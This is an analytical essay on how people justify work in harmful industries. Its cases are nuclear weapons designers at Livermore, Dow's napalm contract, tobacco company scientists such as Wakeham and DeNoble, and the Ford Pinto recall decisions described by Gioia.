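The few designers who had seen explosions above ground, before a 1963 treaty ended such tests, could find it harder to feel in control than younger designers, who had only watched instrument needles. Of the three Gusterson compared, one called the result spectacular. Another felt a heavy foreboding and continued to have misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and he eventually stopped working on weapons.

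### Politics, religion and silence about ethics

More of the designers Gusterson got to know were liberal than conservative, although he had expected to meet Reagan Republicans. Some of the designers had marched for civil rights or against the Vietnam War. Between 70 and 75 percent of his interviewees were active Christians, mostly in mainstream churches, and few saw much conflict between their faith and their work. A few evangelicals troubled him most because they believed that their warheads were part of God's plan to end the world in fire.

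These proportions describe the people he interviewed at Livermore, and he found Los Alamos somewhat more Republican. The top managers may also have differed from the staff. DeWitt, who had become a public critic of the laboratories in the 1970s, wrote that many of them were fairly hawkish and that nobody who disagreed with their outlook rose to a high position. If so, a mostly liberal staff could work for years under leaders who went to Washington to argue for more weapons and against test bans.

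When Gusterson asked the scientists whether they thought about the ethics of their work, they kept telling him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they did but their colleagues didn't. They can't all have been right about their colleagues, and he concluded that people did think about ethics but had nowhere at the laboratory to do it together.

Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, thought most employees had taken the job for the same reason he had, because they needed work and the pay was good, and had given its morality little thought (his remark is from *Nuclear Rites*, reproduced by LASG). Changing sides may have coloured his memory of his colleagues, but DeWitt, who stayed, also emphasised the high pay, job security and generous pensions. King's account of why people joined is compatible with Gusterson's, because someone can take a job for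 the salary and start thinking about its ethics later, when leaving would be harder.

People could also avoid the question by deciding that they didn't really work on weapons. In an account reprinted in LASG's *Personal Ambivalence*, Rosenthal asked three members of a small Sandia group, all working on the same projects, how much of their work was related to nuclear weapons. The technician said about three-quarters, a new PhD said about 5 percent, and an older scientist objected to the question. A Sandia engineer told her that the man who delivered the laboratory's mail was responsible for the bomb too.

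Rosenthal recounts in LASG's *Work Atmosphere* that one young Sandia engineer applied for a transfer to what he called a dream job, but refused it when he realised that his research would go into bombs. He stayed at Sandia and seems to have lost little besides the new job by refusing.

### The designers' case

Paul Brown, a weapons scientist at Livermore, defended nuclear weapons work at a conference on military research. In *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research*, Brown (1989) rejected the idea that he spent his life on something nobody used. He argued that a nuclear weapon is in use every day because it deters attack, and that it has failed if it ever explodes in a war.

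On this view the work must continue even after a country has enough warheads, because the other side's weapons keep changing. If new Soviet missiles could destroy American ones on the ground, each side might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. Designers who make weapons harder to destroy, or less likely to go off by accident, therefore make war less likely. Brown thought technology would give politicians time to solve the underlying conflict, which it could not solve itself.

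He also argued that weapons scientists helped with arms control, because the expertise they used to develop weapons applied directly to controlling them. When the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union was probably breaking a 1974 limit on underground test size, Livermore's own experts concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit and told Congress so. They also found faults in every proposed way of basing the MX missile while the laboratory was designing the missile's warhead.

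The historical record supports this case. The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union then spent four decades as enemies but never fought each other directly, even during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. If nuclear weapons helped even modestly to prevent such a war, they may have saved more lives than almost any other invention. A warhead designer has some reason to feel proud of contributing to that.

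### Belief or rationalisation?

Brown wrote that every year without a major war between the superpowers added to the evidence that deterrence was working, but each year adds only a little. If deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance of getting through the 43 years he counted is 0.99⁴³, or about 65 percent. If the annual risk is only 0.1 percent, the chance is about 96 percent. So 43 years of peace favour the safer estimate by only about 1.5 to 1. Yet over a further century, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 percent at the higher risk and 10 percent at the lower one.

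Deterrence also can't work if the weapons are certain never to be used, a point Brown accepted, quoting the political scientist Joseph Nye. But when Gusterson asked designers whether anyone would ever use their weapons, they told him, "No, of course not." Taken literally, the answer that made them feel better about their work would mean that the weapons couldn't deter anyone, though they may have meant that use was very unlikely.

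Defending deterrence is also different from defending a particular job, because someone could accept that nuclear weapons had kept the peace and still doubt that the world needed another design. Brown himself quoted Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, who thought a stable deterrent needed 500 weapons at most. Brown's answer, that deterrence requires constant modernisation, might be right, but the 43 years of peace he cited are equally consistent with the view that a few hundred old warheads would have been enough.

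Two of the tests for rationalisation described earlier apply to the laboratories. One is whether people would accept the same argument from someone else. Most of Gusterson's designers would not. They thought it would be unethical to design nuclear weapons for countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea, which they considered too unstable or irrational to have them. That difference could be relevant, but it needs evidence, and designers could be careless about the evidence on their own side. One denied that the United States had promised in the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate an end to the arms race. Gusterson was so angry that he posted him a copy of the treaty.

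The other test is whether people change their conclusion when their stated premise fails. In the late 1980s Livermore's managers insisted that they couldn't keep ageing warheads reliable without test explosions. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there, told Congress that they could, by relying on experienced designers and remaking old parts. Congress halted testing in 1992, after the Cold War ended. At a meeting with the energy secretary the following year, one laboratory director said they could manage without tests if they got the same resources they had once had for testing. *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, Gusterson's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, recounts this history. The programme that replaced testing started at $4.5 billion a year and later grew to more than $8 billion, and Livermore's staff came to agree that testing wasn't essential.

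The money did buy the laboratories powerful lasers and supercomputers, so they may have honestly changed their minds, in part, because of what they learned. But the director offered the deal before most of that equipment existed. The laboratories' only constant position was that they should keep their budgets. This gives more reason to doubt their institutional advice on testing than to doubt any individual's belief in deterrence, since Russia still had thousands of warheads.

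Gusterson didn't try to settle who was right. MIT Technology Review's reviewer criticised him for this, and thought he had confused respecting people's stories with giving up judgement about them. Gusterson had arrived in Livermore with nightmares about nuclear war, but he told Dreifus that after years among the designers he no longer had them. He had absorbed their ease with the bomb without being paid to work on it. If living among the designers could calm an opponent of the bomb, their own calm is weak evidence that the danger was small.

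The weapons designers' belief in deterrence was probably both defensible and, for many of them, a rationalisation. The argument for deterrence is serious, and many people with no stake in the laboratories accept it. But most designers seem to have joined for other reasons and adopted the existing argument afterwards, and nothing in their work short of a nuclear war could have shown them that it was wrong.

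People who objected to something less than the weapons themselves could get a hearing, but they risked their careers. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons design programme, thought that the physicists Edward Teller and Lowell Wood were giving policymakers far too hopeful an account of a proposed X-ray laser weapon. His managers preferred that he not write letters correcting them, and he resigned his post. Brown thought that Woodruff was right to be concerned and that he had put a promising career at risk. Woodruff objected only to the exaggeration and went on supporting research on the laser.

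### Dow Chemical and napalm

Several Livermore scientists told Gusterson that they would have felt worse working on napalm, a burning gel that sticks to its victims. Dow Chemical won the contract to make napalm for the US Air Force in 1965, when the Air Force wanted a new formula containing polystyrene, which Dow already produced. After magazines published photographs of burned Vietnamese civilians, Dow became the most common target of student protests in America.

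Dow's president, Doan, defended the napalm contract in a 1967 article, *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow*. He said Dow should make what American soldiers needed in wartime if it could. He quoted letters from soldiers who said napalm had saved their lives, and assurances from military leaders that they took great care to avoid civilians. Students had compared Dow to the German industrialists who pleaded at Nuremberg that they were only following orders. Doan replied that America was a democracy, that Dow had made its own moral judgement of the government's goals, and that it would stop supporting the government if despots took over. He said the company was willing to be judged if history proved it wrong.

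This is a better answer than "we obey orders", because Doan took responsibility and named a condition under which Dow would stop. But that condition was unlikely to be met. The students were accusing the United States of fighting an unjust war and using a weapon cruelly, which a democracy can do without becoming a dictatorship. Doan also counted the American lives that napalm saved without estimating how many Vietnamese it killed, and he took the word of the people dropping it about its effect on civilians.

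Money doesn't explain much of Dow's decision to keep its napalm contract. According to Time's *Students Ire Against Fire*, napalm brought in about $5 million a year, roughly half of one percent of sales, and about 100 of the company's 35,000 employees made it.

The protesters concentrated on Dow's campus recruiters. At Harvard in October 1967, 250 students barricaded a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours. At the University of Wisconsin that month, police with clubs broke up a sit-in. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)* reports that 75 protesters and 10 police officers were injured.

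None of this seems to have reduced the supply of recruits. Time's *Employment How Dow Did* reported that Dow interviewed 9,595 students between September and March, 900 more than the year before. College placement officers thought that the publicity might have helped, and that many students had come to defy the demonstrators. In *Out of protest, a profession*, Koch, one of the applicants at Wisconsin, says the protesters were the only reason he ended up at Dow, where he spent his whole career. Doan could detect no effect on sales or on the quality of the students.

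These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from the company and count interviews rather than hires. Dow's chief recruiter worried about bright, sensitive students who saw a mob outside and didn't feel like pushing through it. Those students wouldn't appear in any count. The figures also don't measure willingness to make napalm, since a new chemical engineer at Dow would almost certainly work on something else, such as plastics or antifreeze, whereas a Livermore designer worked on warheads.

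In May 1968 campaigners described the effects of napalm to Dow's board, which voted to renew its napalm contract anyway. Dow lost the contract a year later when its bid failed, and stopped making napalm. It is unclear whether the protests contributed to this.

### Arms work since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave arms makers a justification much easier to check than deterrence. When a Ukrainian crew shoots down a missile heading for an apartment block in Kyiv, the engineers who built the interceptor can see roughly whom it protected. People at Livermore used to see conventional weapons as dirtier than nuclear ones because armies actually used them, but that view makes less sense for an interceptor.

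In 2008 Gusterson told Caldicott that Ukraine had been persuaded to give up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and he took this as evidence that countries could disarm. Since Russia's invasion, many people have called that decision a mistake. But Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, and nobody can know whether keeping them would have deterred Russia or started a war sooner.

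In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to raise defence and related security spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035, and arms companies will need more engineers to fill the resulting orders. A rise in applications won't by itself show that graduates think better of the work, because applications also rise when an industry has more vacancies or when software companies are hiring less. It is also hard to count the people who stay away, as it was at Dow.

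Protests against arms companies have continued despite the war in Ukraine. Since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, students in Britain and the United States have demonstrated against companies that supply Israel, including at careers fairs. A large arms company may sell to both Ukraine and Israel, and a graduate who joins one to help defend Ukraine usually has no say in where its other products go. Staff at AI companies with military customers now face the same problem.

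## Inside the cigarette companies, 1953 to 1994

Cigarette makers couldn't argue, as weapons designers could, that their product prevented the deaths it threatened to cause, because cigarettes kill the people who buy them. From the 1950s to the 1990s, people at the American tobacco companies mostly said that nobody had proved smoking caused disease, that they were working on a safer cigarette, and that adults were free to smoke. Lawsuits later forced the companies to release their files, so we can compare what they said with what they knew.

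### Private memos and public statements

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, finished a survey of the published research on tobacco and cancer. He told his superiors that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. That December the heads of the major tobacco companies met to agree on a response to such research, as Coraiola and Derry (2020) recount in *Remembering to Forget*. In January 1954 the companies published a "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking was a cause of lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful to health.

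Teague's survey doesn't prove that the Frank Statement was a lie, because it covered only published work by outside scientists, who still disagreed. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the government's fraud case against the companies, the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that there was no scientific consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence before then, while denying it in public. A manager who read Teague's survey in 1953 had good reason to suspect that cigarettes killed people, even if he couldn't yet know it.

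Helmut Wakeham, the research director at Philip Morris, reported in a memo of 15 November 1961 that his staff had confirmed at least traces of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. In the memo, which Kluger quotes in *Ashes to Ashes*, a history of the industry, he also proposed a research programme to develop a "medically acceptable" cigarette. A few months later the company's president, Joseph Cullman, told shareholders that there was "no clinical proof" that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 an unnamed Philip Morris official told Business Week that if anyone found a cancer-causing element in smoke, "we could remove it by the day after." Wakeham had already warned that carcinogens occurred in nearly every class of compound in smoke, and that even reducing them would take seven to ten years.

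When the memo came out in a lawsuit in the 1980s, the company's lawyers replied that Wakeham had never said these animal carcinogens caused cancer in people. The memo doesn't say they did, but Kluger asks why Wakeham would then have wanted a major programme to remove them. In 1963 Wakeham also warned that emphysema and bronchitis might cause the industry more trouble than lung cancer, and he didn't dispute that smoking was linked to all three.

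In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, BAT's American subsidiary, wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The best-known line in the files, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo. Its author called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The author put "body of fact" in quotation marks, so we can't tell what he or she believed about smoking. But the plan didn't depend on the doubt being reasonable, and the industry kept promoting it. In 1982 the scientific director of the industry's Council for Tobacco Research told a House subcommittee that lung cancer "remains a biological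 mystery", according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Boy Who Cried Vape* (2024).

In court the companies defended their statements about disease and addiction as opinions given in good faith. Some of the people who repeated them may have believed them. Most employees never saw these memos, but they all heard the public position. Coraiola and Derry argue that the strategy lasted for almost fifty years because each generation of managers taught it to the next. They quote an informant who said "Everything was scripted" and remembered big black ring binders with instructions on what to say.

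### Recruiting scientists and keeping them

Wakeham had a doctorate from Berkeley and had worked on oil, tyres and textiles before he joined Philip Morris in the late 1950s. He didn't smoke, because his parents were Seventh-day Adventists who believed that smoking desecrated the body. Kluger says ambitious managers usually made at least a show of smoking, but when Cullman noticed that Wakeham had no ashtray, he said only that this might make the new recruit more objective. Wakeham didn't think of himself as a tobacco chemist. He told a newspaper that he was "simply applying scientific facts and methodology to tobacco problems."

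The company gave him ample resources. Within five years of becoming research director in 1960, he had a staff of 500. He brought in Archer Martin, a Nobel laureate, to help train them to separate the thousands of compounds in smoke. He could speak his mind, and senior managers came to his monthly seminars. Like the scientists at Livermore, he had good equipment, interesting problems and colleagues who took him seriously.

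The hope of a safer cigarette also let the companies recruit people who thought cigarettes were dangerous, because a chemist who cared about smokers' health could see it as a reason to take the job. Philip Morris hired William Farone in the mid-1970s, after eight years at Lever Brothers, where he tested the safety of toothpaste and pancake syrup. He told The Washington Post Magazine, in *Reengineering the Cigarette* (1999), that everyone accepted that "the product had to be made less toxic."

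Other employees relied on the claim that smoking had not been proved harmful. James Bowling, who ran public relations at Philip Morris, told The New Yorker in 1963, "We believe there is no connection, or we wouldn't be in the business." He was treating the staff's presence as evidence that cigarettes were safe, but people in any harmful industry could say the same. The argument may have been more persuasive inside the company, where employees could see hundreds of decent, intelligent colleagues and conclude that such people wouldn't all work there if cigarettes killed people, while their colleagues reasoned the same way about them.

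They also got reassurance from respected outsiders. Frank Horsfall, who directed the Sloan-Kettering cancer institute, told Philip Morris officials that there were more carcinogens in a tomato than in a pack of cigarettes. Philip Morris gave his institute $25,000 a year for three years from 1962. Bowling wrote in an internal memo that after the grants began, the institute had started screening its leading tobacco researcher, Ernst Wynder, more strictly before letting him speak in its name. Bowling thought this had "a proper and pleasing effect". His approval makes it hard to believe that he was simply waiting for the science to settle the question.

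Lawyers increasingly decided what the scientists could study and who could read the results. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how Brown & Williamson's legal department screened reports from BAT's foreign laboratories so that people suing the company couldn't obtain them. In 1986 Brown & Williamson's corporate counsel wrote that BAT should "cease producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places" if that information would help plaintiffs. Farone testified that the companies had a "gentleman's agreement" not to study the effects of smoking in the United States, according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris 'Secretly' Conducted Studies on Effects of Cigarette Smoking, Witness Testifies*.

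This was wilful ignorance organised by a legal department, and it allowed many employees to say truthfully that they had never seen proof of harm. The people who carried it out had less of an excuse, because the orders they received taught them something about the product. William Morgan, a chemist who worked for Philip Morris for more than twenty years, said in a 1997 deposition that an official had ordered him in the 1980s to destroy findings of unexpectedly high levels of a suspected carcinogen in Virginia Slims (FAMRI's *Brion Trial* summarises his testimony).

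Employees' home towns gave them another reason to be loyal. R.J. Reynolds was based in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and sold brands called Winston and Salem. Local children could go to the Richard J. Reynolds High School, and local doctors could train at a medical school named after a former Reynolds president. A chemist there who turned against cigarettes risked offending neighbours and relatives as well as an employer. Nobody knows how many people this kept quiet, because company files rarely record what employees said outside work.

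### The safer cigarette

Wakeham's 1961 programme was meant to reduce the irritants and carcinogens in smoke and give the company better control over nicotine. He thought a cigarette low in irritation and nicotine was possible within two to five years. The carcinogens were harder to remove because many belonged to the same chemical classes as the flavours, and he warned that success would take "unfaltering determination".

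Philip Morris brought out two brands with elaborate filters in the early 1960s, but few people bought them. The company also had a legal problem, because calling one brand safer would imply that the others were dangerous. When Cullman admitted to Forbes in 1963 that health worries had started the move to filters, the general counsel reacted angrily. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) explain in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the … Institute of Medicine Report* that work on a safe cigarette declined in the 1980s, partly because the technology had failed and partly because lawyers feared that success would expose the companies to claims over their other brands.

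Smokers got low-tar cigarettes instead. The official test used a machine that took one small puff a minute and collected the tar. Companies put tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. If air made up half of each puff, the machine would collect roughly half as much tar. But smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers, or smoked more intensively until they got the nicotine they were used to, and they took in more tar along with it. The industry called this "smoker compensation", and researchers at Philip Morris were studying it by the early 1980s.

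Low-tar cigarettes seem to have done nothing for smokers' health. The physician and economist Jeffrey Harris reports in *Written Direct Testimony of Jeffrey E. Harris, M.D., Ph.D.* that people who smoked them in the 1980s had about the same risk of lung cancer as people who smoked ordinary medium-tar filter cigarettes. Yet many smokers believed low-tar cigarettes were safer. In *How the Tobacco Industry Continues to Dupe the Public…*, Goldberg (2007) told a Senate committee that the companies had created the demand for them through heavy promotion.

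A chemist who makes cigarettes slightly less toxic can therefore do more harm than good. Suppose that a better filter gives lifelong smokers an extra six months of life on average, and that 100 people switch to it. If 94 of them would never have quit anyway, they gain 47 years between them. Suppose the other six would have quit at 40, which adds about nine years to a smoker's life, but now feel safe enough to continue. Even after counting the six months each gains from the filter, they lose about 51 years between them, more than the other 94 gain. Low-tar cigarettes discouraged people from quitting without giving lifelong smokers even those six months.

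Early believers in low-tar cigarettes had a good excuse, because many public health scientists in the 1960s believed in them too. The excuse was much weaker for anyone who knew that smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more, but who still helped sell the cigarettes.

The premise test gives a mixed result for the scientists who stayed to make cigarettes safer. Farone worked on the problem for eight years and left unhappily in 1984 after a management shake-up, according to *Day 125 William Anthony Farone* (2013), a post on a blog about the government's trial. More than thirty years after his memo, Wakeham told Kluger that he had been "a little bit naive" to expect the industry's critics to welcome a better cigarette, because they really wanted cigarettes to disappear. He may have been right about some of them, but his own company's lawyers prevented it from telling smokers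 that one cigarette was less dangerous than another.

### DeNoble and Mele's rats

In the winter of 1979, William Dunn, who managed psychological research at Philip Morris, called Victor DeNoble, a 29-year-old at the University of Minnesota who studied how animals become dependent on drugs (Salon, *Civil Warrior*, 2000). Dunn wanted him to set up a laboratory to test nicotine analogues, molecules that differ slightly from nicotine. The company hoped to replace the nicotine in cigarettes with an analogue that had the same effect on the brain but didn't strain the heart. Years later, DeNoble testified that he took the job because he thought it could have a "direct, positive impact for society" (*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D.*).

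If the plan had worked, the new cigarette would have been less harmful to the heart but probably just as hard to give up. While builders finished his laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, DeNoble read ten years of company research on nicotine. All of it was based on the premise that people smoked mainly because nicotine was rewarding to the brain, and he never heard anyone at Philip Morris seriously challenge this.

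For the first two years, his managers forbade him to discuss the details of his work with colleagues outside the project. Staff brought the animals in at night or very early in the morning, and only managers at director level or above could get copies of his reports.

DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele wanted to know whether rats would press a lever to get nicotine. They put each rat in a chamber with two levers and connected a pump to its vein. One lever delivered a dose of nicotine and the other did nothing. Other researchers had tried this before, but used food to encourage the rats to press, which made it hard to tell what the rats were pressing for. DeNoble and Mele found that they could do without the food if they delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen.

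The rats learned to press the nicotine lever and kept pressing it, and they pressed more often when each dose was smaller. The researchers gave some rats mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and those rats did not take nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, continued to take it, so the rats were pressing the lever for nicotine's effects on the brain.

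Some of the results suited the company. Nicotine was a weak reward for rats, which worked much harder for cocaine. When the researchers took nicotine away from rats regularly given it, they saw no change in behaviour. DeNoble's supervisor called this finding the "most important for PM and the industry", because withdrawal symptoms were a classic sign of addiction. It was the only study that managers encouraged DeNoble to publish. They refused permission to publish Mele's experiment showing that rats developed a tolerance to nicotine, needing higher doses for the same effect.

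DeNoble also helped the company in ways that are harder to reconcile with making cigarettes safer. His group found that rats pressed more for a mixture of nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, than the sum of the two effects would predict. Executives asked him to find the most rewarding ratio, and he tried. He didn't know whether Philip Morris ever used the result in a cigarette. His managers also asked him to review outside reports that called smoking addictive, so that they would have a public response ready. He wrote the reviews as if he knew nothing of the company's own research.

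In late 1982 he presented his work at the company's New York headquarters. He remembered only one question, from a senior executive who asked why he should risk "a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". In early 1983 lawyers came to the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying its documents.

Managers had allowed DeNoble to submit his paper on the nicotine experiments to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it after peer review. In July 1983, two months before it was due to appear, they told him to withdraw it. They promoted him in August. That November the president of Philip Morris USA visited the laboratory, watched the rats pressing for nicotine and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. The lawyer then asked whether a government agency would use the same test, and DeNoble said it would.

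On 5 April 1984 DeNoble's supervisor congratulated him on his work, then told him to switch off the equipment and kill all the animals. DeNoble was told that the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. He could accept a cash settlement, take a much lower job that his supervisor compared to being a janitor, or stay on the payroll while he looked for other work. He chose to stay on the payroll. When the company called him back the following week to open a safe, the cages, equipment and data were gone.

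DeNoble and Mele had signed confidentiality agreements with no expiry date. In 1985 DeNoble asked Philip Morris for permission to publish, and the company refused. The two men presented some of their work at scientific meetings anyway and sent papers to *Psychopharmacology*. After a company lawyer threatened action, they again withdrew the paper on rats taking nicotine. DeNoble described his reaction to the lawyer's phone call as "Fear, and lots of it." In 1994 he told Congress what had happened.

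Most of this is DeNoble's own account, and he recounted the conversations from memory. But the annual reports, his supervisor's promotion memo and the lawyer's letters support much of it. Philip Morris said it had not censored his research in general and had let him publish some studies, but wouldn't comment on the withdrawn paper (Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine*). The journal's editor called it highly unusual for authors to withdraw a paper after acceptance.

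The withdrawn paper wouldn't by itself have settled whether nicotine was addictive. DeNoble hadn't designed the experiments to test that, and he told his managers at the time that an animal's willingness to work for a drug did not prove the drug addictive. Scientists were still arguing about such experiments in 2007, when Le Foll, Wertheim and Goldberg tested squirrel monkeys in *High Reinforcing Efficacy of Nicotine in Non-Human Primates*. The Surgeon General concluded in 1988 that nicotine was addictive without having DeNoble's paper. The paper's suppression is better evidence of what the company's lawyers feared. One of Philip Morris's outside lawyers wrote in an undated draft report, which SourceWatch reproduces in *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*, that evidence like DeNoble's would strengthen the case that smoking was an addiction.

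### The same excuses in other industries

Tobacco companies justified themselves much as companies in some other industries did. White, Bandura and Bero (2009), in *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, collected internal documents and public statements about research from the tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride industries, and from industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. They coded this material for Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement and found that each industry used all but one of them.

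Chemists, lawyers and publicists in very different businesses had evidently arrived at much the same excuses. But the researchers chose four industries that were already known to harm people and didn't compare them with others, so we can't tell whether harmful companies make these arguments more often. A maker of bicycle helmets facing an unfair lawsuit might also dispute the evidence, criticise its accusers and point to its good works. The result also doesn't show how many employees believed these arguments.

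### Adults who choose to smoke

The companies had emphasised individual choice and will-power since the 1950s, as White, Oliffe and Bottorff (2013) show in *Tobacco and the invention of quitting*. In depositions and trials, 14 senior executives from six companies and the industry's lobbying group relied on the words "information" and "choice". They argued that the industry supplied information, smokers used it to choose, and smokers were therefore morally responsible for the consequences. They paid little attention to whether the information was accurate. The argument was also hard to reconcile with the industry's other defence, since smokers could hardly have knowingly accepted a danger that the companies said nobody had proved.

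A much better version of the argument is that adults may climb mountains, ride motorcycles and drink whisky because they are usually the best judges of what their pleasures are worth to them. American cigarette packets have carried health warnings since 1966. The economist Kip Viscusi found that smokers in a 1985 survey greatly overestimated their chance of getting lung cancer, so it is hard to argue that they smoked because they didn't know the risk. By 1990 nearly half of the living Americans who had ever smoked had quit. Some smokers insist on their own responsibility. *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation of tobacco* quotes a man in a focus group who said, "I still have the ultimate choice." On this view, a tobacco employee doesn't have to show that cigarettes do more good than harm, only that the company sells them honestly to adults who want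 them.

Addiction weakens this argument, because a smoker may buy cigarettes every day even though, on reflection, he would rather not. In surveys, most American smokers have said they would like to quit, but only a few percent succeed in any year. In 1994 Philip Morris replied that scientists disagreed about the definition of addiction, and that smoking didn't meet the traditional one because it didn't intoxicate anyone. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that the company also noted in an internal paper that nicotine replacement often failed and that some people smoked only socially. These are reasonable points about why people smoke, but a smoker who decides to stop and can't has lost some of his freedom of choice, whether or not he meets a definition of addiction.

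The argument also assumes that people choose to smoke as adults. The Surgeon General reported in 1994 that more than four in five adults who had ever smoked daily had tried their first cigarette before they were 18, and about half were smoking every day by then. The companies knew how much they depended on young smokers. In 1973, twenty years after his survey of cancer research, Claude Teague wrote in a memo on new brands for young people that Reynolds "must get our share of the youth market". Harris found that teenagers reacted much more strongly to cigarette prices than people in their twenties who had smoked for years. This may be because the older smokers had more money, but it is also consistent with people becoming less free to stop as they get used to smoking.

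The companies paid for campaigns that told teenagers smoking was an adult choice. A 2008 National Cancer Institute review, quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, concluded that industry-sponsored prevention programmes were generally ineffective and may have led some young people to start smoking. According to *The Policy Dystopia Model*, public relations consultants suggested studying how children saw smoking, but the Tobacco Institute decided against it because it doubted it would get the results it wanted.

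The argument also leaves out people who never chose to smoke. A large European study published in 1998 found that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16 percent higher risk of lung cancer, and Bero reports a similar figure for people exposed at work.

The industry could not have survived by selling only to well-informed 30-year-olds who smoke alone and can stop when they like, though someone could still defend selling cigarettes to them. A tobacco executive who sincerely believed in free choice should have wanted people to know, before their first cigarette, how hard it might be to stop. Philip Morris had some of the best evidence on that question in its Richmond laboratory in 1983 but wouldn't let DeNoble publish it.

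## Engineers who knew of dangerous designs, 1970 to 1990

Unlike tobacco chemists, engineers who build cars and airliners don't need an excuse for their jobs, because these products do far more good than harm. But in the early 1970s, engineers at two companies learned of design faults that could kill people. One worked at Convair, a subcontractor that made parts of the DC-10 airliner, and he wrote a blunt warning to his boss. The other worked at Ford, which made a small car called the Pinto. He collected reports of burning cars and voted twice against acting on them.

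### Dennis Gioia and the Pinto

Dennis Gioia had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and, in his business school classes, railed against the conduct of big companies. When he took a job at Ford in 1972, he told his astonished friends that he could change more from the inside. A year later he was the company's field recall coordinator, who tracked reports of faults and made the first recommendation on which cars to recall. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013; first published in 1992), he tried to explain why he had not recommended recalling the Pinto.

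The Ford Pinto's fuel tank sat between the rear bumper and the rear axle. If another car hit the Pinto from behind, studs on the axle housing could puncture the tank, and sparks could ignite the petrol. Ford crash-tested 11 vehicles before the car went on sale. The tank ruptured dangerously in eight, and Ford had modified the other three to protect it. One possible fix cost $11 a car, but Ford was already making the production tools, and managers discouraged any change that might push the car's price above $2,000 or its weight above 2,000 pounds.

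Gioia repeats the well-known story that Ford rejected the fix because of a cost-benefit calculation. The calculation compared $137 million for repairs with $49.5 million for the deaths, burns and lost vehicles they would prevent, at $200,000 per death. But it covered 12.5 million cars and trucks, about four times the number of Pintos Ford ever built, and it dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford decided to sell an unsafe car. In their view, the Pinto was a routine outcome of separate departments doing their own work.

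Gioia didn't know about the crash tests at first. He had inherited about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety, and he looked for faults that were frequent or had a cause he could trace. The few reports of Pintos burning after slow collisions met neither condition. One came with photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died, and he filed it with the rest. Then he saw a burned Pinto at a depot that some of the staff called the "Chamber of Horrors". Horrified, he put the model up for review. His colleagues wondered why he had bothered, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

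The office reconsidered when it learned about the crash tests. The staff compared the Pinto with rival small cars and concluded that it was "merely the worst of a bad lot", since its tank ruptured at speeds not much lower than theirs did. They again voted against a recall. Gioia left Ford in 1975. Three years later the federal road safety agency determined that the Pinto was defective, and Ford recalled the cars from the 1971 to 1976 model years.

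### When the moral question doesn't come up

Gioia thought the explanation was what psychologists call scripts. People who deal with many similar cases build mental templates that let them sort new information with little effort. A script is a template that also includes what to do next. Gioia's was roughly to send frequent or traceable faults to review and file everything else. When a report looked like an ordinary accident, he filed it without really thinking about it. He couldn't have kept up with the job otherwise, but he tended not to notice anything the script didn't cover.

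The script did not include ethics. In his first months he sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had left someone at risk. He learned to suppress these feelings in order to do the job, and eventually that became part of the script too. Before he joined Ford, he would have argued that the company had an ethical obligation to recall the Pinto, and years later he taught this to his students. But he wrote of his time there, "I remember no strong ethical overtones to the case whatsoever."

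If Gioia was right, theories of moral disengagement and neutralisation don't cover his case, because he never saw a moral question and so had nothing to excuse. He wasn't wilfully ignorant either, since he collected the reports himself. He owned a Pinto throughout that work and later sold it to his sister.

That he drove a Pinto shows he didn't think of the cars as firetraps, but someone who had rationalised the danger away might have driven one too. He was also writing almost twenty years later, as an academic who studied how people in organisations process information. Blaming a script shifts some of the responsibility away from him, somewhat as blaming a superior would, and he conceded that his analysis might look self-serving.

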